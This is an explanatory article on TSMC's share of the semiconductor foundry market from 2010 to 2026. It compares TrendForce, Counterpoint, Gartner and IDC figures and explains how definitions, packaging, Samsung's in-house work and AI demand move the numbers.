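# TSMC's share of the global semiconductor foundry market

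## What a foundry's market share counts

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest semiconductor foundry, a business that makes chips designed by other companies. Its customers include Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Two market research firms, TrendForce and Counterpoint Research, estimate each foundry's share of the industry's revenue every quarter. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, the newest estimate, puts TSMC's share at 75% for the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its second-quarter share at 72.5%. The 60–70% range that many articles still quote is out of date.

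Samsung's foundry division in South Korea comes second, at less than a tenth of TSMC's size. SMIC (the largest Chinese foundry), UMC of Taiwan and GlobalFoundries of the United States rank behind it.

| Company | TrendForce, Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research, Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 72.5% | 73% | 75% |
| Samsung Foundry | 5.9% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| SMIC | 5.4% | 5% | 5% |
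| UMC | 3.9% | 4% | 4% |
| GlobalFoundries | 3.2% | 3% | 3% |
| All others | 9.1% | 7% | 7% |

(Counterpoint rounds most of its shares, so its columns do not add up to exactly 100%.)

TrendForce (2025) published its ranking for the third quarter of 2025 on 12 December 2025, so the ranking for the same quarter of 2026 is probably due soon. TrendForce's and Counterpoint's figures tend to differ by about a percentage point. For the third quarter of 2025, TrendForce put TSMC's share at 71%, according to LaPedus in *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*, and Counterpoint put it at 72%. A similar gap this time would put TrendForce's next figure at about 74%.

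### From design to finished chip

A fabless company, such as Nvidia, designs chips but owns no chip factory, or "fab". Its engineers lay out the circuit to the rules of a particular foundry process and send the foundry a file with the geometry of every layer. A mask-maker turns each layer into a mask, a plate that works roughly as a stencil for light. The foundry then builds the circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 200 or 300 millimetres across (called 8-inch and 12-inch in the trade). It lays down a film, coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, exposes the resist through the mask, etches away the film where the resist pattern leaves it bare, and repeats the process for the next layer. This makes many copies of the chip on the same wafer at once. The whole sequence takes months for an advanced chip.

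Designers must redo much of their work to move a layout from one foundry to another. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a customer needs two or three years to make full use of a complex new technology, and another one or two to bring the product to volume production. He was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had good reason to stress the delay. Still, if he is even roughly right, customers choose a foundry years before the resulting revenue shows up in market share.

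For most chips, the foundry's work ends with the finished wafer. A specialist packaging company then tests the chips, saws the wafer apart, mounts each working chip in a package that connects it to a circuit board, and tests it again. AI processors are the main exception. They need memory very close by, so TSMC's CoWoS method places the processor and stacks of memory side by side on one layer of silicon, then attaches that layer to the base of the package. TSMC sells this service, a form of advanced packaging, alongside wafers, and AI customers want more of it than the company can supply.

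Intel has traditionally done nearly all of this itself. It is an integrated device manufacturer (IDM), a company that designs and makes its own chips. Samsung sells its own chips and also runs a foundry for others, which complicates the statistics.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, labelled in nanometres, such as 5nm or 3nm. A smaller number means a newer and denser process, but the label no longer matches any measured length on the chip. TSMC calls nodes of 7nm and below "advanced". TSMC (2026) reported that these nodes brought in 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026: 3% from 2nm, 30% from 3nm, 33% from 5nm and 11% from 7nm. The rest came from mature nodes, the older processes that foundries use for products such as power, display, sensor and car chips.

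Yield is the fraction of the chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large processors. The customer gets 48 working chips at a yield of 80%, but only 30 at 50%. If the wafer price is the same, each working chip costs 60% more at the lower yield. A foundry can therefore have an advanced process and still fail to win orders for it. Counterpoint Research describes better yield on Samsung's 2nm process, SF2, as the key to winning advanced-node orders.

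### The calculation

A foundry's share is its revenue divided by the revenue of all foundries. TrendForce's second-quarter release gives a revenue and a share for each large company, which is enough to recover the total. TSMC's revenue of nearly $40.2 billion at 72.5% implies a market of about $55.4 billion:

40.2 ÷ 0.725 = 55.4

The other companies agree with this within rounding. Samsung's $3.26 billion at 5.9% implies $55.3 billion. SMIC's revenue, a little over $3 billion, at 5.4% implies about $55.6 billion. TrendForce's total for the ten largest foundries, $53.49 billion, is 96.5% of $55.4 billion, and 96.5% is also the figure in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That leaves just under $2 billion a quarter for every other foundry in the world. (Focus Taiwan gives the top ten's growth of 11.5% as growth on the year before. It is growth on the previous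 quarter: TSMC's own dollar sales rose 12% on the quarter and almost 34% on the year.)

The same method works on Counterpoint's newest figure, 75%. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026), an article for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion, which implies a market of roughly $62 billion. That is about 13% more than Counterpoint's percentages imply for the second quarter, matching the growth Counterpoint gives. So the two firms' markets are nearly the same size, and the firms differ mainly over the smaller companies.

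### What moves the figure

Because market share is measured in dollars, it depends on prices as well as output. A leading-edge wafer sells for several times as much as a mature one, so a company that specialises in the leading edge has a larger share of revenue than of wafers. A price rise can also increase a company's share without any increase in output. In *Foundry 2.0*, a release from the research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) put TSMC's latest increase in wafer prices at more than 5%. If TSMC alone raised its prices by 5% and every foundry shipped the same amount as before, TSMC's share would rise from 72.5% to about 73.5%. The real effect is probably smaller because rivals have raised prices too. According to TrendForce, Samsung raised its foundry prices for 5/4nm and newer nodes in the second quarter.

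Revenue also lags production. TSMC began high-volume production at 2nm in the fourth quarter of 2025, but 2nm first contributed to its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Market share is therefore some months out of date as a measure of who leads in a new technology.

Market share measures a foundry's revenue, not the computing power of the chips it makes, so a dollar from a phone processor counts as much as a dollar from an AI accelerator. Accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to the company, and smartphone chips made up 29%. TSMC's share of the world's AI processors could therefore be well above or below 75%, though it is very likely higher because so much of that work needs advanced nodes. The foundry rankings do not list that share separately.

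A foundry's market share also depends on whether analysts count the chips it makes for its own company. Samsung's foundry division makes chips for outside customers and for Samsung's own chip business. Counterpoint Research notes under its 2025 tables that it includes the in-house logic work. Its 2026 tables have no such note, though the series continues without a visible break. TrendForce does not explain how it treats Samsung in its second-quarter ranking. Counterpoint's 6.9% share for Samsung that quarter works out to about $3.8 billion, half a billion more than TrendForce's figure. In-house work may explain some of the gap, but Samsung does not publish separate foundry revenue, so both firms have to estimate it and may do so differently.

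The foundry market excludes chips that Intel makes for itself. Intel runs some of the most advanced factories in the world, but it is not among TrendForce's ten largest foundries. This exclusion matters because in-house production on Intel's scale is large relative to a market of $55 billion a quarter. For example, adding $5 billion of such production to TrendForce's total would lower TSMC's share from 72.5% to 66.5%, without any change in TSMC's output or sales.

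Including packaging, by contrast, inflates TSMC's share. TrendForce's revenue figure for TSMC matches the company's total reported revenue, $40.20 billion, so it covers packaging as well as wafers. On the January 2026 call, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that advanced packaging contributed slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025, up from about 8% in 2024, and that he expected a low-teens percentage in 2026.

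It is tempting to take a tenth off 72.5% and arrive at 65%. That is too much, because TSMC's packaging revenue is in the total as well and has to come out of both places. If *s* is the published share and *p* the packaging fraction of TSMC's revenue, the share without packaging is

*s*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *sp*)

With *s* at 72.5% and *p* at 10%, TSMC's revenue falls to $36.2 billion, the market to $51.4 billion, and the share to 70.4%. With *p* at 13%, closer to what Huang expects for 2026, the share is 69.6%. The correction therefore lowers TSMC's share by two or three percentage points. This may be too much, because rivals such as Samsung also sell packaging, and their figures may need the same correction. If packaging made up the same fraction of every foundry's revenue, removing it would leave TSMC's share at 72.5%.

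The correction has grown with packaging. It was a little under two percentage points in 2024 and is closer to three now, so packaging accounts for about one point of the rise in TSMC's share since then.

### Foundry 2.0

All of these figures cover what research firms call the pure-play foundry market, which counts only revenue from contract chipmaking. TSMC now prefers a broader definition, "Foundry 2.0", which it introduced on its July 2024 earnings call. This adds packaging, testing, mask-making and manufacturing by IDMs other than memory makers. On the January 2026 call, Wei described it as "all logic wafer manufacturing, packaging, testing, mask-making and others".

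For 2023, TSMC put the foundry industry at $115 billion under the old definition and nearly $250 billion under the new one. Its own revenue that year was about $69 billion either way, so its share fell from about 60% to 28%.

Since then, TSMC's share has also risen on the wider measure. TSMC put it at 34% for 2024. On the January 2026 call, the company reported that its dollar revenue grew 35.9% in 2025, to $122 billion, while the Foundry 2.0 industry grew 16%. Those growth rates imply a 2025 share of just under 40% (34% × 1.359 ÷ 1.16). Counterpoint estimates the 2025 share at 38% of a $320 billion market. Zeng forecast 44% for 2026.

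| Year | Whose figure | Size of market | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | TSMC, old definition | $115 billion | about 60% |
| 2023 | TSMC, Foundry 2.0 | nearly $250 billion | 28% |
| 2024 | TSMC, Foundry 2.0 | about $264 billion (implied) | 34% |
| 2025 | Calculated from TSMC's growth rates | about $306 billion | about 40% |
| 2025 | Counterpoint, Foundry 2.0 | $320 billion | 38% |
| 2026 | IDC forecast | not given here | 44% |

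IDC's forecast fits what TSMC expected in January, when Wei predicted growth of 14% for the industry and close to 30% for TSMC. Those rates would raise a starting share of 38% to 43%, or one of 40% to 45%. TSMC has since grown faster than Wei predicted, with third-quarter revenue up 41% from a year earlier. Whether its share ends up above 44% depends on how the rest of the wide market has done, and much of that market has little to do with AI.

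The wider market is harder to measure, which helps explain why estimates of TSMC's share for 2025 range from 38% to 40%. Counterpoint Research (2026) divides this market into foundries, non-memory IDMs, packaging and testing companies, and a remainder of photomasks and others. The IDMs are the difficult part because their sales include more than manufacturing. When Intel sells a processor, the price also covers design, software, marketing and profit, whereas TSMC's revenue from an Nvidia chip contains none of Nvidia's margin. Counting Intel's full sales would overstate the size of the market and understate TSMC's share. IDC therefore counts non-memory IDMs mainly by the value of their manufacturing output. This is sensible, but a factory that supplies its own parent has no market price for its wafers, so their value has to be estimated.

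TSMC said in 2024 that it changed the definition because the old boundary had blurred, with IDMs entering the foundry business and TSMC itself moving further into packaging. Some commentators suspected that TSMC wanted to attract less antitrust scrutiny, since a company with 28% of its market is a less obvious target than one with 60%.

The packaging half of TSMC's explanation has held up well. Packaging now brings in more than a tenth of its sales, and Huang allotted 10–20% of a 2026 capital budget of $52–56 billion, or about $5–11 billion, to advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. Research firms have also adopted the wider definition. Counterpoint Research argues that chip companies are changing from manufacturers in a production chain into "technology integration platforms", and it publishes Foundry 2.0 figures alongside the narrower ones.

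The half about IDMs looks weaker. PSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, placed tenth in TrendForce's second-quarter ranking with revenue of $432 million. Intel was not in the top ten, so either its sales to outside customers were smaller than that or TrendForce did not count them. Most of what the IDMs add to the market is also no substitute for TSMC's services. A fabless company that needs 3nm wafers cannot get them from a carmaker's chip supplier that runs old processes for its own products.

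The antitrust reading rests on the timing and the convenient result, and neither proves intent. It also depends on the new label being of much use to TSMC. A competition authority would normally define the market itself, based on what a customer could buy instead. For leading-edge wafers, that market would be narrower than the pure-play one, and TSMC's share of it would presumably be higher than 72.5%. The new definition may still have helped TSMC with politicians and the press, because a headline number has more influence on them.

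The pure-play share is the better guide for a company that has designed a chip and needs someone to make it, because it covers the firms that take such orders. It is also the better measure of TSMC's bargaining power over its customers, though a rough one, because it combines products as different as 3nm processors and display drivers. Foundry 2.0 measures how much of the world's spending on making and packaging non-memory chips goes to TSMC, including spending at factories that work only for their owners. An investor who wants to know how much room TSMC has left to grow would use this figure.

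## 2010 to 2023: the share rises from about half to three fifths

TSMC had nearly half of the foundry market in 2010 and just over three fifths by the end of 2023. The published share rose unevenly. It gained almost four percentage points in 2014, was back at about the 2014 level in the third quarter of 2021, and then gained eight points in little more than two years.

No research firm covers the whole period on one set of rules, so the series joins figures from several. Gartner's figures for 2010 and 2011 are in Semiconductor Digest's *Top 10 semiconductor foundries in 2011* (2012), and those up to 2015 are in its own *Worldwide Semiconductor Foundry Market Grew 16.1 Percent in 2014* (2015) and *Worldwide Semiconductor Foundry Market Grew 4.4 Percent in 2015* (2016). Nearly all the later figures are TrendForce's. Two of these come from TrendForce (2018) and TrendForce (2019), and the rest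 from press reports: Evertiq's *TSMC's still the top dog among global semiconductor foundries* (2017), eeNews Europe's *Samsung foundry set to outpace TSMC in fourth quarter*, Jeong's *The 3Q Foundry Market Grew by 12%*, and Evertiq's *Top 10 foundries report nearly 20% QoQ revenue decline in 1Q23* and *Global top 10 foundries Q4 revenue up 7.9%*. The annual figure for 2022 is from IDC's *Worldwide Semiconductor Foundry Market Grew 27.9% YoY in 2022* (2023).

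| Period | TSMC | Samsung | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 47.1% | 1.4% | Gartner, in Semiconductor Digest |
| 2011 | 48.8% | 1.6% | Gartner, in Semiconductor Digest |
| 2013 | 49.8% | 5.7% | Gartner |
| 2014 | 53.7% | 5.1% | Gartner |
| 2015 | 54.3% | 5.3% | Gartner |
| 2016 | about 55% | about 8% | TrendForce, in Evertiq |
| 2017 | 55.9% | 7.7% | TrendForce, in Evertiq |
| First half 2018 | 56.1% | – | TrendForce |
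| Q3 2019 | 50.5% | 18.5% | TrendForce |
| Q4 2020 | 55.6% | – | TrendForce, in eeNews Europe |
| Q3 2021 | 53.1% | 17.1% | TrendForce, in Jeong |
| 2022 | 55.5% | – | IDC |
| Q4 2022 | 58.5% | 15.8% | TrendForce, in Evertiq |
| Q1 2023 | 60.1% | 12.4% | TrendForce, in Evertiq |
| Q3 2023 | 57.9% | 12.4% | TrendForce, in Evertiq |
| Q4 2023 | 61.2% | 11.3% | TrendForce, in Evertiq |

### Samsung and the breaks in the series

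The worst breaks in the series are easiest to see in Samsung's column, where its share jumps between 2011 and 2013 and again between 2017 and 2019. Both jumps are mostly due to changes in what the research firms counted.

The earlier jump concerns Apple, whose phone and tablet processors Samsung made at the start of the 2010s. Gartner left that work out of its 2011 ranking, so Samsung came ninth with $470 million. Another research firm, IC Insights, included it. Its ranking for 2012, which MacSurfer reproduced, put Samsung third with $4.3 billion, 89% of it from Apple. Without Apple, Samsung would have had about $470 million and come ninth again.

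Counting Samsung's work for Apple as foundry revenue also lowers TSMC's share. IC Insights put the twelve largest foundries at 90% of the market, which implies a total of about $39.4 billion for 2012. TSMC's $17.2 billion was about 44% of that. Without Samsung's work for Apple, its share would have been 48%, close to Gartner's figures for 2011 and 2013. Gartner later began counting Samsung's revenue from newer Apple processors (the A6, A6X and A7) but not from the older ones. Under Gartner's 2011 rule, TSMC's share for 2014 would have been nearly 56%.

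Samsung's later jump comes from chips it makes for itself. TrendForce ranked Samsung fourth in the first half of 2018. TrendForce's *Global Top Ten IC Foundries Ranked for 1Q19* (2019) ranked it second and showed TSMC's share down to 48.1%. TrendForce attributed Samsung's position to work for System LSI, the division that designs Samsung's own chips, and estimated that only about 40% of the foundry's revenue came from outside customers. Real growth can't explain the jump, because TrendForce expected Samsung's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2019 to be only about 3.3% higher than a year earlier. Excluding the in-house 60% from that quarter's figures would raise TSMC's share from 50.5% to about 57%, slightly above its 2018 level.

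TSMC revised its own count at about the same time. It first put its 2018 share at 56% and that year's market at $61 billion. A year later, its *Letter to Shareholders* gave a 51% share for 2018, and its *Company Profile* put the 2019 market at $67 billion, unchanged from 2018. The extra $6 billion is probably mostly Samsung's in-house work too, since 60% of an 18.5% share of that market would be about $7 billion.

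Both changes added Samsung chips to the market total, so the published series understates TSMC's gains. TSMC's 61.2% share at the end of 2023 would be roughly 64–66% by the method TrendForce seems to have used before 2019, depending on whether in-house chips made up 40% or 60% of Samsung's foundry revenue by then.

The switch from Gartner to TrendForce in 2016 matters less, though other counts from those years differ widely. IC Insights' *Pure-Play Foundry Market Surges 11% in 2016 to Reach $50 Billion!* (2017), which excludes Samsung, gives TSMC 59% for both 2015 and 2016. IC Insights' figures for 2017, reported in Evertiq's *Foundry market dominated by TSMC* (2018), give TSMC $32.2 billion of a $62.3 billion market, or 52%.

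### Why the lead grew

Each new node costs more to build than the last, and a foundry spends much of the money before it sells any wafers. If a factory costs $10 billion and makes a million wafers over its life, construction adds $10,000 to the cost of each wafer. With half as many orders, it adds $20,000, and customers will not pay the difference if a busier foundry offers the same process. TSMC's capital spending in 2019 was $14.9 billion, which was 43% of its own revenue but three times UMC's total sales in 2017.

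Volume also improves yield. Engineers trace defects by running wafers and examining the failures, so the foundry that runs the most wafers has the most to learn from. Some of that knowledge carries over to the next node, along with the equipment. In its *Market/Business Summary* for 2016, TSMC expected 7nm yield to rise very quickly because more than 95% of the tools were compatible with those for 10nm. SMIC, by contrast, began making 45nm chips in early 2012, more than three years after TSMC, and TrendForce reported that it was still struggling with 28nm yield in 2018.

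Good yield then helps to win the next large customer, whose orders help pay for the next factory. The 28nm node is an example. *TSMC outpaces foundry rivals in revenues per wafer* (Elliott, 2014) reported IC Insights' forecast that pure-play revenue from 28nm and below would rise 72% in 2014, to $12.3 billion, while revenue from older nodes would rise only 4%. IC Insights expected TSMC's revenue per 200mm-equivalent wafer to be $1,328 that year, compared with about $1,050 at GlobalFoundries and $770 at UMC.

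TSMC's newer processes explain much of its advantage over UMC, but not all of its advantage over GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries got 57% of its sales from 45nm and below, almost the same as TSMC's 60%, but earned about a fifth less per wafer. TSMC's sales at those nodes were nearly six times as large as GlobalFoundries'.

Apple moved its main phone processor to TSMC at 20nm in 2014. Besides yield, Apple probably also considered that Samsung was its largest competitor in phones and its opponent in court, whereas TSMC sells no chips of its own. Apple could hardly have moved two years earlier, when TSMC was running at over 100% of capacity and had little leading-edge production to spare. Gartner credited 28nm and 20nm with raising TSMC's revenue by $5 billion in 2014. The foundry market grew by $6.5 billion, so TSMC took nearly four fifths of the growth.

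A foundry that offers a new process early can also sell it before prices fall. Gartner described price competition at 28nm as exceptionally strong in 2015, when more foundries had begun volume production of one version of the process. UMC was one of the foundries that caught up late, and *UMC Slashes Capex* (Patterson, 2018) reported that its 28nm sales were floundering.

### The field thins

UMC stopped competing to develop the most advanced processes soon after reaching 14nm. *UMC Breaks into 14nm* (Patterson, 2017) reported that the new process brought in 1% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2017, when UMC was already cutting its investment budget. By the fourth quarter the figure was only 2%. In *A new chapter for UMC*, a Digitimes interview with the company's co-presidents, the interviewer says that UMC decided at about the same time to improve its 14nm and 12nm processes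 and suspend research on anything smaller.

GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7nm in August 2018. UMC's co-president, Chien Shan-chieh, ruled out taking its place and said cost and technical difficulty were probably part of why GlobalFoundries stopped, according to CDRinfo's *UMC and GLOBALFOUNDRIES Won't Develop 7nm Technology*. TSMC gained from the exit because AMD, a large GlobalFoundries customer, was moving its products to TSMC's 7nm process. TrendForce expected AMD's move to reduce GlobalFoundries' revenue from 12nm and 14nm. By about 2019, SemiWiki counted only two leading-edge foundries, TSMC and Samsung.

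Gartner (2019) noted that Intel's 10nm process was also delayed, although Intel's chip revenue still grew 12.9% in 2018. The delays had no direct effect on TSMC's share because the foundry count excludes chips that Intel makes for itself. They probably helped TSMC indirectly by giving AMD a chance to win processor sales with chips made by TSMC.

Samsung continued to compete with TSMC, and TrendForce reported in March 2019 that Samsung wanted 25% of the foundry market by 2023. The next month, Samsung announced a plan to invest 133 trillion won by 2030 and lead the world in logic chips, the processors and other non-memory chips that make up most leading-edge foundry work. Its foundry share was 18.5% that autumn, 17.1% two years later and 11.3% at the end of 2023, less than half the target. It has since fallen to about 6%. Samsung's customer base was part of the problem. eeNews Europe's *Foundries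 booming near term but Samsung faces risks* reported that TrendForce expected Qualcomm to take its next flagship phone chip to TSMC, leaving Nvidia and Samsung itself as Samsung's major 5nm customers.

### Huawei's orders and the shortage

In 2020 TSMC lost one of its largest customers, the Chinese company Huawei, whose design arm HiSilicon had been a major user of the 7nm process. Chinese customers accounted for 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, up from 9% in 2016, and Huawei was probably responsible for much of that increase. In May 2020 the US government barred foundries that use American equipment from making Huawei's chips without a licence, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September.

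The loss of Huawei's orders had little visible effect on TSMC's market share. TrendForce estimated the share at 55.6% in the fourth quarter of 2020, the first full quarter without Huawei, up five points from the third quarter of 2019. In Taiwan News' *TSMC, other foundries' revenue expected to reach new high in 2021* (2020), TrendForce linked growth in the second half of the year partly to demand for Huawei components, which is consistent with a rush to stock up before the deadline. TrendForce also noted, in a report that TechPowerUp carried, that other phone brands raised production to win Huawei's buyers. Sales at MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer and TSMC customer, rose 38.1% in 2020, which Gartner (2020) attributed to the disruption at Huawei. TSMC seems to have regained much of the lost work through orders from other companies.

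The global chip shortage did more to hold the share down. TrendForce reported in May 2021 that capacity had been short since 2020 and that various foundries were raising their prices. Its figures imply that TSMC's revenue rose by about a fifth between the fourth quarter of 2020 and the third quarter of 2021, while the rest of the industry's rose by roughly a third, so TSMC's share fell from 55.6% to 53.1%. The starting figure was an estimate made before the quarter ended, so the true fall may have been smaller. A fall is plausible, though, because customers buy whatever wafers they can get in a shortage, and a foundry with older processes can fill its factories at good prices. Samsung also benefited as its plant in Austin, Texas, recovered from a cold wave that had interrupted production, and Samsung regained some share in the fourth quarter, according to a TrendForce report in TechPowerUp.

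### The flat years, and what ended them

TSMC's published share was 53.7% in 2014 and 53.1% in the third quarter of 2021. These figures are hard to reconcile with any account in which technical leadership raises market share, because TSMC's technical lead clearly widened over those years. IC Insights' *TSMC's Leading-Edge Fab Investments Set Stage for Sale Surge in 2H19* (2019) forecast that TSMC's 2019 sales from processes below 40nm would be more than seven times those of GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC combined.

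TSMC's share grew slowly between 2014 and 2021 partly because the market total included Samsung's in-house chips. Without them, TSMC's share in 2021 would have been about 57–59%. That is still only three to five points higher than in 2014, and TSMC had gained almost four points in 2014 alone.

TSMC's share also grew slowly partly because its new nodes were replacing its own older ones. When a customer moves from one TSMC process to the next, TSMC gains share only if the customer spends more. SemiWiki predicted that TSMC's share would keep growing with FinFET processes, which use fin-shaped transistors and are much harder for rivals to copy than older designs. These processes rose from 33% of TSMC's revenue in late 2016 to 50% in late 2018, yet its market share rose by only about a point. The next year was similar. Nodes of 16nm and below went from 41% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2018 to 50%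 in 2019, but its total revenue grew only 1.3%, so sales from its older nodes must have fallen by about 14%.

Demand for chips made on older processes was also strong at times. In the first half of 2018, there was a shortage of capacity for 200mm wafers, which foundries use mostly for those processes. TrendForce expected two specialists, Vanguard and Hua Hong, to grow by 15.1% and 13.5%, compared with 7.7% for the whole market. Meanwhile, weak demand for premium phones was holding TSMC back. Cost, volume and yield explain why TSMC won so many orders at each new node, but its share of the whole market also depended on how much customers spent on new nodes compared with older ones.

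That balance changed after the shortage. IDC put TSMC's annual share at 53.1% in 2021 and 55.5% in 2022. Customers then cut their orders to use up stock, which hurt TSMC's rivals more than TSMC. In the first quarter of 2023, TSMC's revenue fell 16.2% from the previous quarter while Samsung's fell 36.1%, and TSMC's share passed 60%. It fell to 57.9% in the third quarter, then rose to 61.2% in the fourth. *Global Top 10 Foundries Q4 Revenue Up 7.9%* (TrendForce, DRAMeXchange, 2024) attributes that rise mainly to the new 3nm process and the launch of Apple's latest phones.

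TSMC's revenue that quarter, $19.66 billion, was slightly lower than a year earlier. In all of 2023, TSMC shipped 12.0 million wafers (in 12-inch equivalents), down from 15.3 million in 2022, according to its *Operational Highlights*. Wafer revenue fell by only 5.5%, because TSMC earned about 20% more per wafer in Taiwan dollars, which had weakened against the US dollar.

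## 2024 to 2026: AI demand lifts the share above 70%

TSMC's published share rose from 61.2% at the end of 2023 to 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, a gain of 11 points in two and a half years, compared with 14 points in the previous thirteen years. *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Chang and Huang, 2026) gives TrendForce's annual figures as 64.4% for 2024 and 69.9% for 2025. The quarterly figures below are also TrendForce's, taken either directly from TrendForce or from LaPedus and Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

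| Period | TSMC revenue | TSMC share | Samsung share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $90.0 billion* | 64.4% | about 9.4%* |
| 2025 | $122.5 billion | 69.9% | 7.2% |
| Q2 2025 | $30.2 billion* | 70.2% | – |
| Q3 2025 | $33.1 billion | 71.0% | 6.8% |
| Q4 2025 | $33.7 billion | 70.4% | 7.1% |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | about 72%* | about 6.5%* |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 72.5% | 5.9% |

(Asterisks mark figures calculated from TrendForce's growth rates and totals.)

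TSMC's share for the first quarter of 2026 is an estimate. TechNews' *AI 續強、消費供應鏈提前備貨發酵，第一季全球十大晶圓代工營收季增 3.7%* (2026) reports that revenue at the ten largest foundries grew 3.7% from the previous quarter, which puts it at about $48 billion. These foundries usually have about 97% of the market, so TSMC's revenue of $35.9 billion was about 72% of the total. Counterpoint's figure for the same quarter was 73%, four percentage points higher than a year earlier, according to 권 (2026), *대만 TSMC, 1분기 파운드리 점유율 73%…삼성전자는 7%*.

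### How unequal growth moves the share

A company's share rises only if it grows faster than its rivals. If *s* is its old share, *g* its growth and *h* the growth of all its rivals together, the new share is

*s*′ = *s*(1 + *g*) ÷ [*s*(1 + *g*) + (1 − *s*)(1 + *h*)]

TSMC's share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, while its revenue grew 36.1%. These figures imply that the rest of the industry grew 6%, from about $49.8 billion to $52.8 billion. TSMC added $32.5 billion, about 92% of the industry's growth that year.

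When a company grows faster than its rivals, the same gap in growth adds fewer percentage points to a large market share than to one near 50%. Another year like 2025 would raise a 50% share to 56%, but a 72.5% share only to 77%.

TSMC's share dipped at the end of 2025 because its revenue grew 2.0% that quarter while its rivals' grew 5%, including 6.7% at Samsung and 8.4% at GlobalFoundries. The third quarter had been unusually strong for TSMC because Apple was stockpiling chips for new iPhones and production of Nvidia's Blackwell processors was at its peak, according to TrendForce's *Consumer Electronics and AI Product Launches Lift 3Q25 Top-10 Foundry Revenue* (2025). Nothing in the figures suggests that TSMC lost a customer.

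TSMC's rivals have done better in 2026. The other nine of the ten largest foundries grew by about 10% in the second quarter, helped by consumer electronics customers buying early. TSMC took nearly 80% of the new revenue, as 童 (2026) pointed out in *全球晶圓代工產值再創新高*. Its share barely moved because it already had over 72% of the market and gains share only when its portion of new revenue is higher than that.

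TSMC expects fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*) and full-year revenue growth of about 44% in 2026 (张, *台积电法说会*). If rivals' revenue grows by 10–20% over the year, TSMC's annual share will be about 74–75%.

### More wafers, and more money for each

TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers (in 12-inch equivalents) in 2025, 16% more than in 2024, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). Revenue rose 36%, so revenue per wafer rose by about 17% and contributed about as much to revenue growth as volume did.

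Packaging accounts for roughly three points of that 17%, since TSMC counts packaging sales in its revenue but not in its wafer shipments. The rest came from higher prices for existing processes and a shift towards newer, more expensive ones. The shift probably contributed more, though the split is uncertain because TSMC doesn't publish a price list. In the fourth quarter of 2025, shipments fell 3% but revenue rose, and 3nm grew from 23% to 28% of wafer revenue. TrendForce attributed the higher average price to demand for 3nm. IDC's estimate of TSMC's latest price increase, a little over 5%, also suggests that much of the rest came from the shift.

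The table compares TSMC's figures for the third quarter of 2026, from 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, with those for a year earlier, from TSMC and The Motley Fool's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). High-performance computing (HPC) is the revenue category that covers AI processors and other data-centre and computer chips.

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
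| Total revenue | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion |
| 2nm, share of wafer revenue | – | 8% |
| 3nm | 23% | 33% |
| 5nm | 37% | 28% |
| 7nm | 14% | 10% |
| All advanced nodes | 74% | 79% |
| HPC, share of total revenue | 57% | 68% |

TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing (HPC) rose from about $18.9 billion to $31.8 billion over the year, accounting for 95% of the company's revenue growth. Revenue from everything else, including phones, grew by about 5%.

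If wafer revenue grew as fast as the total, sales from 3nm and 2nm together rose about two and a half times. Sales from 5nm grew by only about 7%, even though that generation includes the 4nm processes for Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300, as heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* explains. Weak demand is an unlikely reason, since TrendForce reported that 5/4nm was fully booked in the second quarter. TSMC has also been converting some of its 5nm equipment to make 3nm chips.

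### The leading edge and the "90%" figure

Many articles state that TSMC makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The figure seems to come from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body. According to the report, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10nm in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8%. That figure is now seven years old and measures factory capacity in Taiwan rather than TSMC's output. The cut-off also excluded Intel's 10nm process, which was about as dense as TSMC's 7nm.

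Newer figures allow a rough estimate of TSMC's share of advanced-node revenue. If packaging was 13% of its third-quarter revenue and wafers were the rest, advanced nodes brought in about $32 billion. Neither UMC nor GlobalFoundries makes chips at 7nm or below, so the main competitors are Samsung and SMIC. Counterpoint's market-share figures imply total foundry revenue of about $4 billion for Samsung and $3.1 billion for SMIC. Even if all of that revenue came from advanced nodes, TSMC's share would be 82%. If half of Samsung's revenue and a fifth of SMIC's did, it would be about 92%.

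90% is a reasonable estimate of TSMC's share of advanced foundry revenue today, though the old report is poor evidence for it. Including the chips Intel makes for itself would lower the figure.

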